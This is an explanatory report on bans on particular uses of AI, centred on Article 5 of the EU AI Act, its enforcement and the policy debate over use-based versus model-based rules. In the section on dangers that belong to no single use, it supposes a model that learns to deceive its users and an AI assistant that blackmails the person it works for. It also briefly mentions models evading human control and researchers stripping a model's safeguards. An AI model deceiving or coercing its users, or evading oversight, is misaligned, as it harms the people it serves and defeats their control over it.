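# Bans on particular uses of AI: how far they can be enforced without evaluating models

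## What is a ban on a use of AI, and what does it take to enforce one?

A use-based prohibition forbids a particular use of artificial intelligence, regardless of what the underlying system can do. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, includes a list of such bans. Some nuclear-armed states have pledged that a human will always decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and governments have discussed limits on weapons that select their own targets for years. Advocates of such rules cite as an advantage that an authority can enforce them by observing what people do, without measuring what a model can do. How far that holds depends on what the authority would have to prove.

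Article 5(1)(e) of the AI Act forbids anyone to market, put into service or use an AI system that builds or enlarges a facial recognition database by untargeted scraping, which means automatically copying faces in bulk from the internet or CCTV footage. The fifth post in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the data protection think tank Future of Privacy Forum, divides the rule into four conditions, all of which must be met for the ban to apply.

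To enforce the EU's ban on untargeted scraping of faces, an investigator must first show that a company marketed the scraping tool, put it into service or used it. A price list or a server log would be enough. The company can't defend itself by saying it never sold the tool, because the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) count a developer's deployment of its own system as putting it into service. The investigator must also show that the tool created or expanded a facial recognition database. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Commission takes "database" to mean any collection organised for rapid search by computer, even a temporary one or one spread over several machines. Facial recognition need not be the database's only purpose, so long as the database can be used for it. The third condition is that an AI tool did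 the scraping without targeting a particular person or group. To check this, the investigator would read the crawler's code and its list of starting addresses, which would help show whether it collects every face it finds or searches for specific people. Finally, download records would show whether the pictures came from the internet or CCTV footage, as the ban requires.

She would also want to know when the database was built, because the ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and the Forum's analysts think it does not cover the use of a database that somebody built earlier. And she would have to find out what the company does with the pictures, because the ban does not cover scraping faces to train a generator of fictitious people. It also does not cover scraping voices or using a scraper with no AI in it.

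She never needs to know how accurately the system matches faces. The closest precedent supports this, though it rests on the GDPR, the EU's older data protection law. Between 2022 and 2024, the Italian and French authorities each fined Clearview AI, an American face-search company, €20 million, and the Dutch authority fined it €30 million. The breaches they found concerned how the company collected and handled people's pictures. For instance, it had no lawful basis for the processing and failed to honour rights of access and erasure.

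### Use, capability and outcome

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sorts prohibitions by what they target. The scraping ban targets a use. A capability-based prohibition forbids a system that can do a specified thing, whatever anyone uses it for. For example, a rule might forbid releasing any model that could give a layperson substantial help in making a biological weapon. A developer would break that rule by releasing such a model, even if no customer ever asked it about pathogens. An outcome-based prohibition forbids a specified harmful result, whatever the design or intent. Under a rule against causing a regional blackout with AI, a grid operator whose software failed by accident would be as much in breach as a saboteur.

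Each kind of ban requires a different kind of enforcement. To enforce a ban on a use, an authority investigates what somebody did. A ban on a capability requires testing before release. For outcomes, the law relies on reports of serious incidents and on holding whoever caused the harm liable afterwards.

Bans on uses and bans on capabilities differ in what the authority has to establish. To enforce a ban on a use, it has to show that someone did the forbidden thing, whereas for a ban on a capability it has to show that the model could do it. The wording of a ban may not reveal this difference, because legislatures nearly always address persons, and even "no company shall release a model that can do X" is a rule about conduct. Schwab and colleagues chose a finer scheme for that reason. Some provisions also combine kinds, such as the AI Act's ban on manipulative systems, which covers both a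 use and an outcome because it requires a certain kind of technique and significant harm, actual or reasonably likely.

Schwab and colleagues think that the emphasis on uses has a drawback, because a capability can be tested for in advance but a use can be punished only after it occurs. In their abstract they conclude that "enforcement waits on harm". That is a little too strong. The scraping ban covers marketing as well as use, so an authority could act against a company that advertises the tool before any faces are in the database. The law has to wait for a forbidden act, which may come well before any injury. But if the first forbidden act is itself the disaster, enforcement will come too late to prevent it.

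### Five requirements

Any ban needs a described act, a person bound by it, someone who notices a breach, proof, and a penalty. If one is missing, the others have little effect. Schwab and colleagues apply the same reasoning to duties to report serious incidents. They say such a duty cannot be enforced in practice if it lacks a recipient, a trigger, a deadline or a consequence.

People use a ban's description of the prohibited act to know what to avoid, and inspectors use it to know what to look for. The four conditions of the scraping ban serve both purposes fairly well, but the ban does not cover similar acts that fail to meet all four.

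The AI Act's bans apply mainly to providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity, so someone who points a face-recognition camera at her own front door is not a deployer. One company can be both if it builds a system and then uses it. The European Commission gives the example of an employer that uses software to infer the emotions of staff. The employer breaks a ban even if the supplier's terms of use prohibited such monitoring, and the employer is the deployer, not the individual manager who runs the software on its behalf.

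If a product has only one function, the seller's own description may supply much of the evidence needed to enforce a ban. The Act defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use the provider gives for it in instructions, advertising or technical documents. The description of a *general-purpose model* doesn't supply the same evidence, because such a model, like the language models behind chatbots, can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. The same model may draft letters for one customer and rate employees' moods for another, and neither product shows what else the model could do. The Commission nevertheless applies the bans to systems built on such models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's opening post in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission expects providers, too, to keep off the market any system that is reasonably likely to behave, or be used,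 in a prohibited way.

Breaches of a ban can be hard to notice. National authorities can open a case on their own initiative or after a complaint, but people rarely complain about a database they have never heard of. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of what customers do with it. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its trained parameters, the numbers set during training, so anyone can run and alter the model on their own machines, where no supplier can record its use. Fifty-six percent of the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues collected give no indication of who would notice a breach.

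According to *Prohibited practices*, a guidance page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, Article 5 of the EU AI Act requires each case to be assessed on its own facts, the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the bans mean. A breach can cost up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Evaluating a model and examining the evidence

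The claim that a use-based ban needs no model evaluation is narrower than the claim that it needs no technical expertise, though the two are easily confused. *Model evaluation* means testing a model to learn what it can do or tends to do. Evaluators set the model tasks, try to provoke it into misbehaving, or compare what people achieve with and without its help. An engineer who reads a crawler's code or a server's logs after the event learns what somebody made a program do, without testing a model. This work still takes technical expertise, so an authority that employs only lawyers would struggle to investigate a scraping case.

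Schwab and colleagues make a related distinction between evaluation, which measures what a model does, and verification, which checks whether a claim about it holds. They class audits and certification as verification. The inspector in the scraping case is more like an auditor than a model evaluator, although she checks a company's behaviour rather than a model.

Enforcing a capability-based ban requires a way to test models and a threshold for deciding which ones fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop paper, argues that "meaningful uplift", the phrase policy documents use for the help a model might give to a maker of biological weapons, identifies the right concern but lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Schwab and colleagues report that no prohibition in their collection defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect. A regulator enforcing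 one of the capability bans in that collection would therefore have to choose a test and decide what counted as failing it.

A use-based ban avoids that difficulty but has a smaller, similar one. "Untargeted" is a matter of degree, and many tools combine targeted and untargeted scraping. The Commission says that only the untargeted part of such a tool's scraping is unlawful, so someone has to examine the system to identify that part.

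### What governments have written down

The best count so far of each kind of ban is the mapping by Schwab and colleagues, published in August 2026. It covers the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions: the United Kingdom, Germany, France and Switzerland in Europe; Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, India and Australia in Asia and the Pacific; Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East; South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya in Africa; and Canada, Brazil, Peru and Chile in the Americas. The researchers call them AI middle powers, meaning places that influence how the world uses and regulates AI but host no developer of the most capable models.

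The researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and bills published by 30 July 2026. They included documents that defined general-purpose AI or a recognised subclass of it, such as generative AI, or that contained provisions responding to risks specific to general-purpose AI. They collected 382 provisions from the 101 documents that qualified. They usually made one record for each section of a document, copied the text word for word, and assigned each prohibition a single target (use, capability or outcome). They also recorded its legal form, such as whether the ban was absolute or conditional. A language model proposed the codes for most records, and a researcher checked every field against the original.

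The study excludes the United States and China because they host the leading developers. It also excludes defence and national security because governments often regulate them through unpublished documents, so the researchers could not tell whether a missing rule was secret or did not exist. The figures therefore do not cover nuclear launch or autonomous weapons. The researchers also excluded court rulings and most voluntary promises by companies. They chose the jurisdictions by hand and warn against generalising from them.

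Within those limits they found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use-based prohibitions are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability-based ones. The researchers don't give a share for the outcome-based ones.

Not all of the 127 provisions counted here as prohibitions are worded as outright bans. In the EU, 28 of 29 are worded that way, with phrases such as "shall not", as are 12 of 14 in Brazil. Most of those in Japan and Taiwan prescribe precautions, and a company that has taken the precautions has complied even if the harm then occurs. Those in Australia, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates mostly use "should". Some of the 127 are in bills that no parliament has passed. Each record covers one section of text, so the totals also depend on how finely drafters divided their documents.

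Use-based prohibitions are more often legally binding than capability-based ones, which suggests that use bans are easier to legislate, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. Ten of the 24 capability-based prohibitions come from the United Arab Emirates, which has only two binding provisions of any kind in the collection. The low share of capability-based prohibitions that are binding therefore partly reflects one government's preference for ethics guidance.

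A better reason to expect use bans to have more force is that governments can reach the firms that use AI. None of these governments can license or tax the foreign companies that build the leading models, but they can reach the employer, bank or online platform that uses one, often through a regulator that supervised the same firm long before AI. Schwab and colleagues find that prohibitions are most concentrated where an older body of law, such as criminal law or online safety regulation, could be used to impose them. Capability bans have no such older law to build on in these countries' AI law. However, the study examined only legal texts, recording what each provision requires and of whom, and did not observe whether any authority has acted on it.

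## Why ban uses instead of regulating models?

Supporters of use-based rules argue that such rules are easier to enforce. Some also believe that a model by itself is neither safe nor unsafe, and if they are right, a law about models regulates the wrong thing.

### Harm depends on context

*AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) starts with the example of phishing. A phishing email might tell the recipient that a deadline is near and ask her to click on a link. Nothing in the wording is malicious, and the harm comes from the web page behind the link, which is not given to the model that drafts the email. To make a model refuse every phishing email, a developer would have to make it refuse to write emails, including those for honest marketing departments.

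They find the same pattern in biology, where most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask concerns synthetic biology in general. It also holds for disinformation, because even a model that refused to write anything false could summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could then add a misleading frame. They cite research on social media in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did.

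Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its output, and give email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses as examples. They also want companies that host models to monitor and report misuse, because an analyst who can read hundreds of queries from one account has far more information than a model answering one of them. This supports use bans only indirectly. If an act is wrongful because of its purpose and setting, a law against it has to describe them.

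Cullen (2024) replies directly in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objecting that some precautions do make sense at the level of the model and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor already concede part of this by making an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They originally made another exception for intimate images of adults who had not consented, but withdrew it because a model cannot tell whether someone consented. They still think a developer may reasonably block all nude images. The disagreement is about how much harmless use a refusal would prevent. Refusing to write emails would prevent a great deal of harmless use, and refusing to draw nudes would prevent rather little. Refusing to help with dangerous pathogens probably falls somewhere in between.

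Their essay is also mainly about misuse, in which a person with a bad purpose uses a model that works as intended, and they say the argument applies less strongly to accidents and several other failures. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts two kinds of safety work. Safety engineers judge a self-driving car against the roads, speed limits and weather it will meet, whereas researchers who study the most advanced models usually worry about properties that go beyond any one application, such as an ability to evade human control. Knowing the context helps much more in judging a car than in judging a model that could evade control wherever it ran.

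### The maker of a general tool

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard reaches a similar conclusion by considering what toolmakers can guarantee. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) responds to a white paper that proposed safety standards for developing the most capable models and ways to enforce them. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose device such as a pen or a computer will never do harm. A state that insisted on such a guarantee for AI would have to deny the public access to the models themselves and allow only restricted services like ChatGPT. People inside the companies would keep full access, which would give them a great advantage over outsiders if the technology became very powerful. Howard expects that outsiders would then steal the models or train their own, which he estimated in 2023 would cost about $100 million.

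Howard prefers the ordinary rule of liability, under which a person who does harm with a general tool is liable and the toolmaker is not. In a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced, he adds that if makers were liable for every misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could afford to make such tools. The venture capital firm a16z compares models to hammers, saying that the law punishes an attacker who uses one but has no separate rules for how hammers are made. The firm has a commercial interest in light regulation of developers, though that doesn't make the comparison wrong.

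The comparison is incomplete, however, because the law regulates some makers before anyone gets hurt. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes three American examples. The aviation regulator certifies aircraft designs, the drug regulator reviews laboratory and clinical research before a medicine reaches the market, and the nuclear regulator requires a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it.

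A defender of use-based rules can answer that an aircraft has a known job against which an inspector can test it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that a regulator who relied on capability tests would have to foresee every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that did not exist when the model got its certificate. But legislators who write a list of forbidden uses also have to foresee how people will use models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, think this will be immensely hard, since advanced models may open up new kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity. Still, an incomplete list of banned uses forbids the uses on it, while an incomplete safety certificate may falsely reassure people.

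The proposal in Howard (2024), *What policy makers need to know about AI*, involves more testing than the slogan "regulate usage, not development" suggests. Howard discusses SB 1047, a Californian bill on large models that failed later that year. He distinguishes releasing a model, which means giving its weights and code to somebody else, from deploying it, which means running a system that uses them. He asks legislators to cover only deployed systems, including those a company runs internally. But he would keep a threshold based on computing power, and he recommends his approach partly because people can test a deployed system carefully to learn how it behaves. His proposal would therefore move the evaluation from the model to the finished system.

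### Published weights and freedom of speech

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, its trained parameters, nobody can recall them. Arbel, Tokson and Lin, in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, note that Llama 2, a leading open-weight model of its day, fits on most modern smartphones and takes little more than an hour to download. Changing what a published model does also takes little training. Howard gives the example of Dolphin, a version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 retrained for about 0.03 percent of the original training time. Qwen 2 had called Taiwan an inseparable part of China, but Dolphin called it a sovereign state with a disputed status. By that stage, a rule for the original developer can do little. A ban on a use still binds whoever runs the copy, though that person may be hard to find.

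Arbel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Because nobody can contain a released system or regulate every application of it, they want the law to apply during development and before release. They open with an experiment in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent about $200 to strip the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. The altered model then gave step-by-step advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe is not the hardest part of making a biological weapon. Still, their conclusion looks right for any use that could kill very many people the first time it happens. It is much less compelling for fraud, which courts can punish and banks can insure against.

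In the United States, controls on publishing model weights may also violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of a *prior restraint*, a rule that stops people from publishing something, for example by requiring a licence first. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the State Department refused him permission under its export rules. He sued and won, and an appeal court held that his source code was protected speech because cryptographers use such code to express ideas to one another. The court later withdrew its opinion and the government settled, so the decision is not binding, but other courts have followed its reasoning. If weights are like source code, a law that requires approval before publishing them would be open to the same challenge.

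Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, thinks model weights differ from source code. Programmers can read source code, but no engineer can read several billion numbers and understand them, and people exchange weights chiefly to make machines run. Mark and Scher agree that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, and they expect that a licensing scheme for releases could survive in court even if weights are protected. They are less confident about secrecy rules for AI research, which the government could defend only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Paradis (2024), by contrast, argues in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* that such laws should face the most demanding test American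 courts apply. Lawyers have not settled whether weights count as protected expression, a question Trevino and Nikolich (2026) were still examining in *Securing the Weights*.

Even if Paradis is right, that doesn't clearly favour use-based rules. Rozenshtein allows that a limit on sharing weights may violate users' rights if it keeps them from using the model, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game. The policy analyst Dean Ball, in a passage Zvi quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, asks how to show that the creation, distribution and use of advanced AI are all protected expression. A court that accepted all of that would also have to scrutinise some bans on uses. The argument has no direct force outside the United States. It seems the weakest of the reasons for preferring use-based rules.

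### Countries without a frontier developer

Most countries are home to none of the leading AI companies, often called *frontier developers*. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that the governments of such countries cannot steer how American and Chinese companies build their models. He thinks a developer could enlist the US administration against any European rule that became truly burdensome. He would rather these countries prepared for AI by strengthening their defences against criminals who use it and by protecting their economies. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting advanced AI to their own governments and economies.

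Leicht recommends resilience rather than use bans, though his reasoning could easily be extended to support them, since a government that cannot inspect a laboratory in California can still tell its own police not to buy a product. Part of his argument, however, counts against some bans. He regards a condition for entering a large market as a rule on development if companies have to change how they build their models to meet it. A ban on selling certain systems could therefore provoke the same American resistance as a rule on training. Bans on use by domestic employers or police forces are less likely to provoke it, but they don't stop an attacker abroad from running a model against the country's hospitals, which is one reason for Leicht's interest in defences.

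### Acting before there is a trusted test

Regulators who want to limit what models can do still lack agreed numbers for terms like "meaningful uplift", but they can already establish whether a company scrapes images of faces. *Before we can regulate AI, we need to know its boundaries* (2024), a commentary in West Hawaii Today, argues more generally that specific harmful uses, such as deepfakes that spread disinformation, are easier for governments to measure and penalise.

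SB 1047 shows how hard it is to regulate models without a trusted test. The bill used the amount of computing as a proxy for danger, covering models whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> mathematical operations. A later amendment added that the computing must have cost at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that nobody had shown models above the line to be especially likely to cause a catastrophe. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, which by their account could outperform many frontier models at coding and mathematics although it almost certainly fell below the line. The larger o1 performed better when it had more time to work on a question, an improvement that a threshold based on training does not measure. The computing used in training was also hard to measure, because it was unclear whether a developer should include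 the computing that produced artificial training data, or count computing twice when a failed training run restarts from an earlier point.

Arbel and colleagues think ignorance about AI justifies precaution. They favour a *maximin* approach, choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad, which they think is early oversight of the technology as a whole. A newsletter essay, *How should AI be regulated?*, discusses the opposite suggestion, that a government which doesn't know what it is regulating should perhaps do nothing for now.

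Ball and Ramakrishnan have a subtler objection. They think a law on frontier AI should, at least for now, mainly aim to reduce ignorance, and a government learns little about what the next model can do from banning a use. They suggest placing duties on any company that spends more than, say, $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. An accountant can check that figure without testing a model, which is a good objection to the claim that only a use-based rule can apply now. But the figure only identifies which companies to watch, and testing is still needed. One of the duties Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss is to disclose major new capabilities and dangerous tendencies, and a company can only discover those by examining its models.

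### Do rules on uses regulate more?

Howard and a16z assume that use-based rules leave more freedom than rules on models, but some critics think the reverse. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* (Ball, 2024) quotes Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who complains that regulating by use often produces "a far broader regulatory scope" than regulating the technology. It also quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who fears that under use-based rules somebody would have to check everyone's use of everything, while a rule for laboratories leaves users alone.

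Ball called this a serious misunderstanding. He said critics of model regulation like himself wanted laws on conduct that ignore the technology, so that fraud is treated the same whether or not the fraudster used AI. He also disliked use-based rules. He gave the example of a GPT-4o demonstration in which a researcher pointed his phone's camera at himself and asked the model to guess his mood. The AI Act forbids using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, although a teacher may lawfully judge a pupil's mood by looking at the pupil's face. Ball wondered whether ChatGPT had just become illegal in European classrooms. A reader commented on the post that this example proved Hammond's point about Europe.

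By 2025 Ball was making much the same complaint as Hammond. He and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until mid-March of that year. Its framework also appeared in at least a dozen other states. The bill would have required developers, distributors and business users of AI, except small businesses, to write risk management plans and impact assessments for any system whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to services such as banking or to opportunities such as a job. It defined a decision so broadly that, on their reading, an employer might have needed both documents to draft a job description with a chatbot, or to advertise the job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees it. They add that business users would have faced technical questions that expert researchers might struggle to answer, and that some would have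 given up on AI.

This is strong evidence against broad duties on users of AI, but weaker evidence against bans. HB 1709 required paperwork for a huge class of lawful activities, whereas a firm that has never scraped faces doesn't have to do anything to comply with the scraping ban. The emotion example is more troubling because even a fairly narrow ban covered something a general-purpose product can do on request. Laws on conduct, which Ball prefers, would avoid the oddity that a ban may cover an AI scraper but not a simpler program that collects the same faces. But they wouldn't help when people object to the machine's role itself, as with a computer that decides to launch a nuclear weapon.

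Rules on models also may not stay narrow. Another post by Ball, *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* (2024), describes a hypothetical agency that legislators set up to prevent AI catastrophes but that finds few to prevent. When parents begin to teach their children at home with AI, teachers' unions and their allies in the legislature press the agency to investigate. Its staff already supervise the models, so they gradually become regulators of education. One of Ball's readers answered that without such an agency, a scandal might lead to a worse law, passed in a panic. Ball's scenario is untested, but it shows why a narrow statute may not remain narrow.

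### Dangers that belong to no single use

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main objection is that use-based rules miss dangers that don't come from users' conduct. A model might learn during training to deceive people, and its users, who may be the victims, will generally be unable to detect this. If an AI assistant blackmails the person it works for, that person has done nothing that a use ban could sensibly forbid. Other dangers come from how a developer runs its company. It might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire somebody who sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan use these dangers to argue for regulating the company as a whole, and against rules on models as well as rules on uses.

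Arbel and colleagues add that many risks are inherent in the technology and exist wherever it operates. Two of their examples fit this description poorly: algorithms that reproduce old discrimination by sorting people using historical data, and systems that infer private details from records of people's communications. In both cases someone is using the system to sort people or infer details about them, and a legislature could forbid that use. The description fits highly capable autonomous systems better, since Arbel and colleagues think the danger comes from those systems being powerful and hard to predict.

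Harms can also build up from many permitted uses. Leicht argues in *AI Is Not A Product* that if smartphones and social media damaged teenagers' mental health, which is disputed, no single phone or application did the damage, and stricter rules for each product would not have prevented it. He expects the same of AI companions and advisers. He would rather regulate developers and the computing power, data and models that go into AI. He accepts that this would fail to prevent some avoidable harms in the near future, including some scams.

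Howard responds to worries about training by arguing that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model cannot hurt anyone until somebody uses it. Even if that is right, a ban on uses may not work. Legislators can forbid a use only if they can say beforehand what is wrong with it, and asking an assistant to book a flight is an ordinary use even when the assistant is deceptive.

### Worth having and sufficient

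People in this debate often confuse the claim that bans on particular uses are worth having with the claim that they are enough. The critics mostly accept that some are worth having. Ball and Ramakrishnan say some use-based regulation may be warranted, and Arbel and colleagues would let legislatures pass laws against AI fraud or discrimination alongside their broader scheme. A defender of a particular ban has to show that it prevents real harm without burdening honest users too much, but doesn't have to show that it prevents every other harm.

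To show that use bans are enough, an advocate would have to show that every serious danger involves an act that legislators can describe in advance, and that someone within reach of the law commits the act while there is still time to stop the danger. The arguments for use-based rules don't establish this. Narayanan and Kapoor show that controls inside a model do badly against phishing, but use bans could also fail. The lack of trusted tests is a reason to begin with acts that an authority can observe, but it doesn't show how much danger lies outside those acts. Howard comes closest to arguing that use bans are enough, but even he wants safety checks and audits before anyone connects AI to some sensitive infrastructure.

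## What does the EU AI Act prohibit, and who enforces it?

The AI Act is the fullest example so far of binding law that bans particular uses of AI. The Future of Privacy Forum describes it as the first law to draw "red lines" for AI. The term slightly overstates the bans, because it usually means a limit that holds in all circumstances, and four of the eight original bans have exceptions.

### The eight original practices

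The table condenses the original wording of Article 5, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full. For the first seven practices, the law forbids placing such a system on the market, putting it into service or using it, but for the eighth it forbids only the use.

| Forbidden practice | Who is bound | Conditions | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Providers and deployers | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially by impairing an informed decision, and significant harm results or is reasonably likely | None |
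| (b) Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation | Providers and deployers | The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, and significant harm results or is reasonably likely | None |
| (c) Social scoring: rating people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics | Providers and deployers | The score leads to bad treatment in an unrelated context, or to unjustified or disproportionate treatment | None |
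| (d) Predicting whether a person will commit a crime | Providers and deployers | The prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime |
| (e) Scraping faces | Providers and deployers | The scraping is untargeted, draws on the internet or CCTV, and creates or expands a facial recognition database | None |
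| (f) Inferring emotions | Providers and deployers | The person is at work or in an educational institution | Medical or safety reasons |
| (g) Biometric categorisation: sorting individuals by bodily data such as their faces | Providers and deployers | The aim is to infer race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data; categorising biometric data in law enforcement |
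| (h) Real-time remote biometric identification: recognising people at a distance as they pass | Whoever uses it for law enforcement | The place is open to the public | Strictly necessary searches for missing people and victims of certain crimes; preventing imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks; finding suspects in listed serious crimes |

A police force that uses live identification under one of the exceptions must keep unusually extensive records. Its country must first have passed a law allowing such use. The force must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get permission for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency it may start without permission, but it must apply within 24 hours, and if permission is refused, it must stop at once and delete the data and results. It must also notify two authorities of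 each use, and they report to the Commission every year. The other seven bans create no such records, so enforcers have to find violations by other means.

The Act may still regulate a system that it doesn't ban. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that most systems covered by an exception to a ban count as *high-risk*, which means the Act permits them but imposes duties such as risk management and human oversight. Emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools is also high-risk. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk duties for such systems until 2 December 2027. Until then, a shop that uses emotion recognition on its customers has to tell them and obey data protection law, but the AI Act imposes few other duties on it.

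### Two additions in 2026

The same regulation added two bans, which will apply from 2 December 2026. The first covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. Its main target is "nudification" apps, which turn an ordinary photograph into a nude. The second ban covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material.

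Under both bans, developers may still build systems that are technically able to produce such material, as the regulation's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles) confirm. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system to make the material on purpose, so someone who gets a nude picture by accident does not break them. A provider breaks them by supplying a system meant for that purpose, or one that foreseeably and repeatedly produces the material and lacks adequate safeguards.

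The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoonish bodies, nudes of unidentifiable people, or edits that reveal nothing more, such as brightening an existing picture. In exceptional cases, doctors may also use such systems to treat a patient who cannot consent. The ban on child abuse material has exceptions for police investigations and for testers who check whether a system complies. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, points out that the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 do not cover either of these added bans, so companies preparing for December cannot rely on them.

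### Marketing, putting into service and using

A provider places a system on the market when it first makes the system available in the EU in the course of business. This applies whether or not the provider charges for the system, and whether customers download it, access it through the cloud or receive a physical copy. A provider puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a deployer for first use, or starts using the system itself, for its intended purpose. The Act doesn't define *use*. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission reads the word broadly, to include misuse and to cover any point in a system's life after it has been placed on the market or put into service.

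A vendor of software that tells employers how their staff feel places it on the market by offering it for sale, and puts it into service by supplying it to the first customer. The customer uses it by switching it on. As with the scraping ban, an authority could act on the offer alone. Four of the bans, those on crime prediction, face scraping, emotion inference and biometric categorisation, are slightly narrower than the others because they prohibit putting a system into service only if this is done for the forbidden purpose.

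In its published answers to questions about the Act, the European Commission says that Article 5 applies to AI systems regardless of when they reached the market. Many older high-risk systems, by contrast, are exempt from the new duties until someone significantly changes them. The Commission also says that the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people apply to *AI agents*, systems that take actions as well as produce text, and that their makers may need to design safeguards against both.

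### Military, defence and national security systems

The Act does not apply to AI systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Future of Privacy Forum quotes an example from the Commission's guidelines in which a company offers a remote identification system for several purposes, including law enforcement and national security. That company must comply with the Act because law enforcement is not exempt. The Act does not cover a system that only an intelligence service uses, solely for national security.

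The exclusion removes autonomous weapons and nuclear command from Article 5, so any limits on them have to come from other agreements. It also means that an outsider may be unable to tell whether a secret surveillance system is breaking a ban or is exempt from it. The Act also exempts purely personal use and most research, testing and development before a system reaches the market.

### Who enforces the bans

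National *market surveillance authorities*, which check whether products on sale are safe and lawful, do most of the enforcement. Each member state chooses one or more. Ireland published a bill in February 2026 that would divide enforcement of Article 5 by sector. Its central bank would enforce the bans in the financial services it regulates, its Workplace Relations Commission would handle emotion inference at work, and its media regulator would handle certain practices on online platforms. The Data Protection Commission would enforce other parts, which the bill had yet to specify. A new AI Office of Ireland would coordinate them all. This gives each case to people who know the industry, but someone with a complaint may struggle to work out where to send it.

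The European AI Office, which is part of the Commission, is solely responsible for two groups of systems. The first group is systems built on a general-purpose model by the same company or corporate group that developed the model. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. The first group has exceptions, including systems used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions.

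The AI Office supervises the providers of these systems, but supervises deployers only if they belong to the same group as the provider. If a company sells a chatbot built on its own general-purpose model, and an unrelated employer uses the chatbot to infer how staff feel, the AI Office would be responsible for the company and a national authority for the employer. If the chatbot came from a start-up that had licensed somebody else's model, a national authority would normally be responsible for both the start-up and the employer. A third enforcer, the European Data Protection Supervisor, oversees the EU's own institutions and agencies.

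The European Union's amending regulation gives the AI Office powers much like those of a cartel investigator. Its officials can demand information, enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices during an inspection. If the company resists, they can ask the national authority for help, including police if necessary. They can also order a company to preserve documents, give access to its AI systems and explain them. The office may appoint outside experts, so it could have a system tested if a case depended on what the system does.

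A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the office to step in, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. The office can end an investigation without a fine by accepting the company's promises to change and making them binding. Otherwise, it must send the company its preliminary findings before deciding, and must publish its decision. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

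### August 2025 or August 2026?

Sources give two dates for the start of enforcement. The Future of Privacy Forum writes that Article 5 became enforceable on 2 August 2025, and the law firm Paul, Weiss gives the same date for regulators' powers in *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices*. The European Commission gives 2 August 2026, both in its answers to questions and in its first annual review of the bans, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026).

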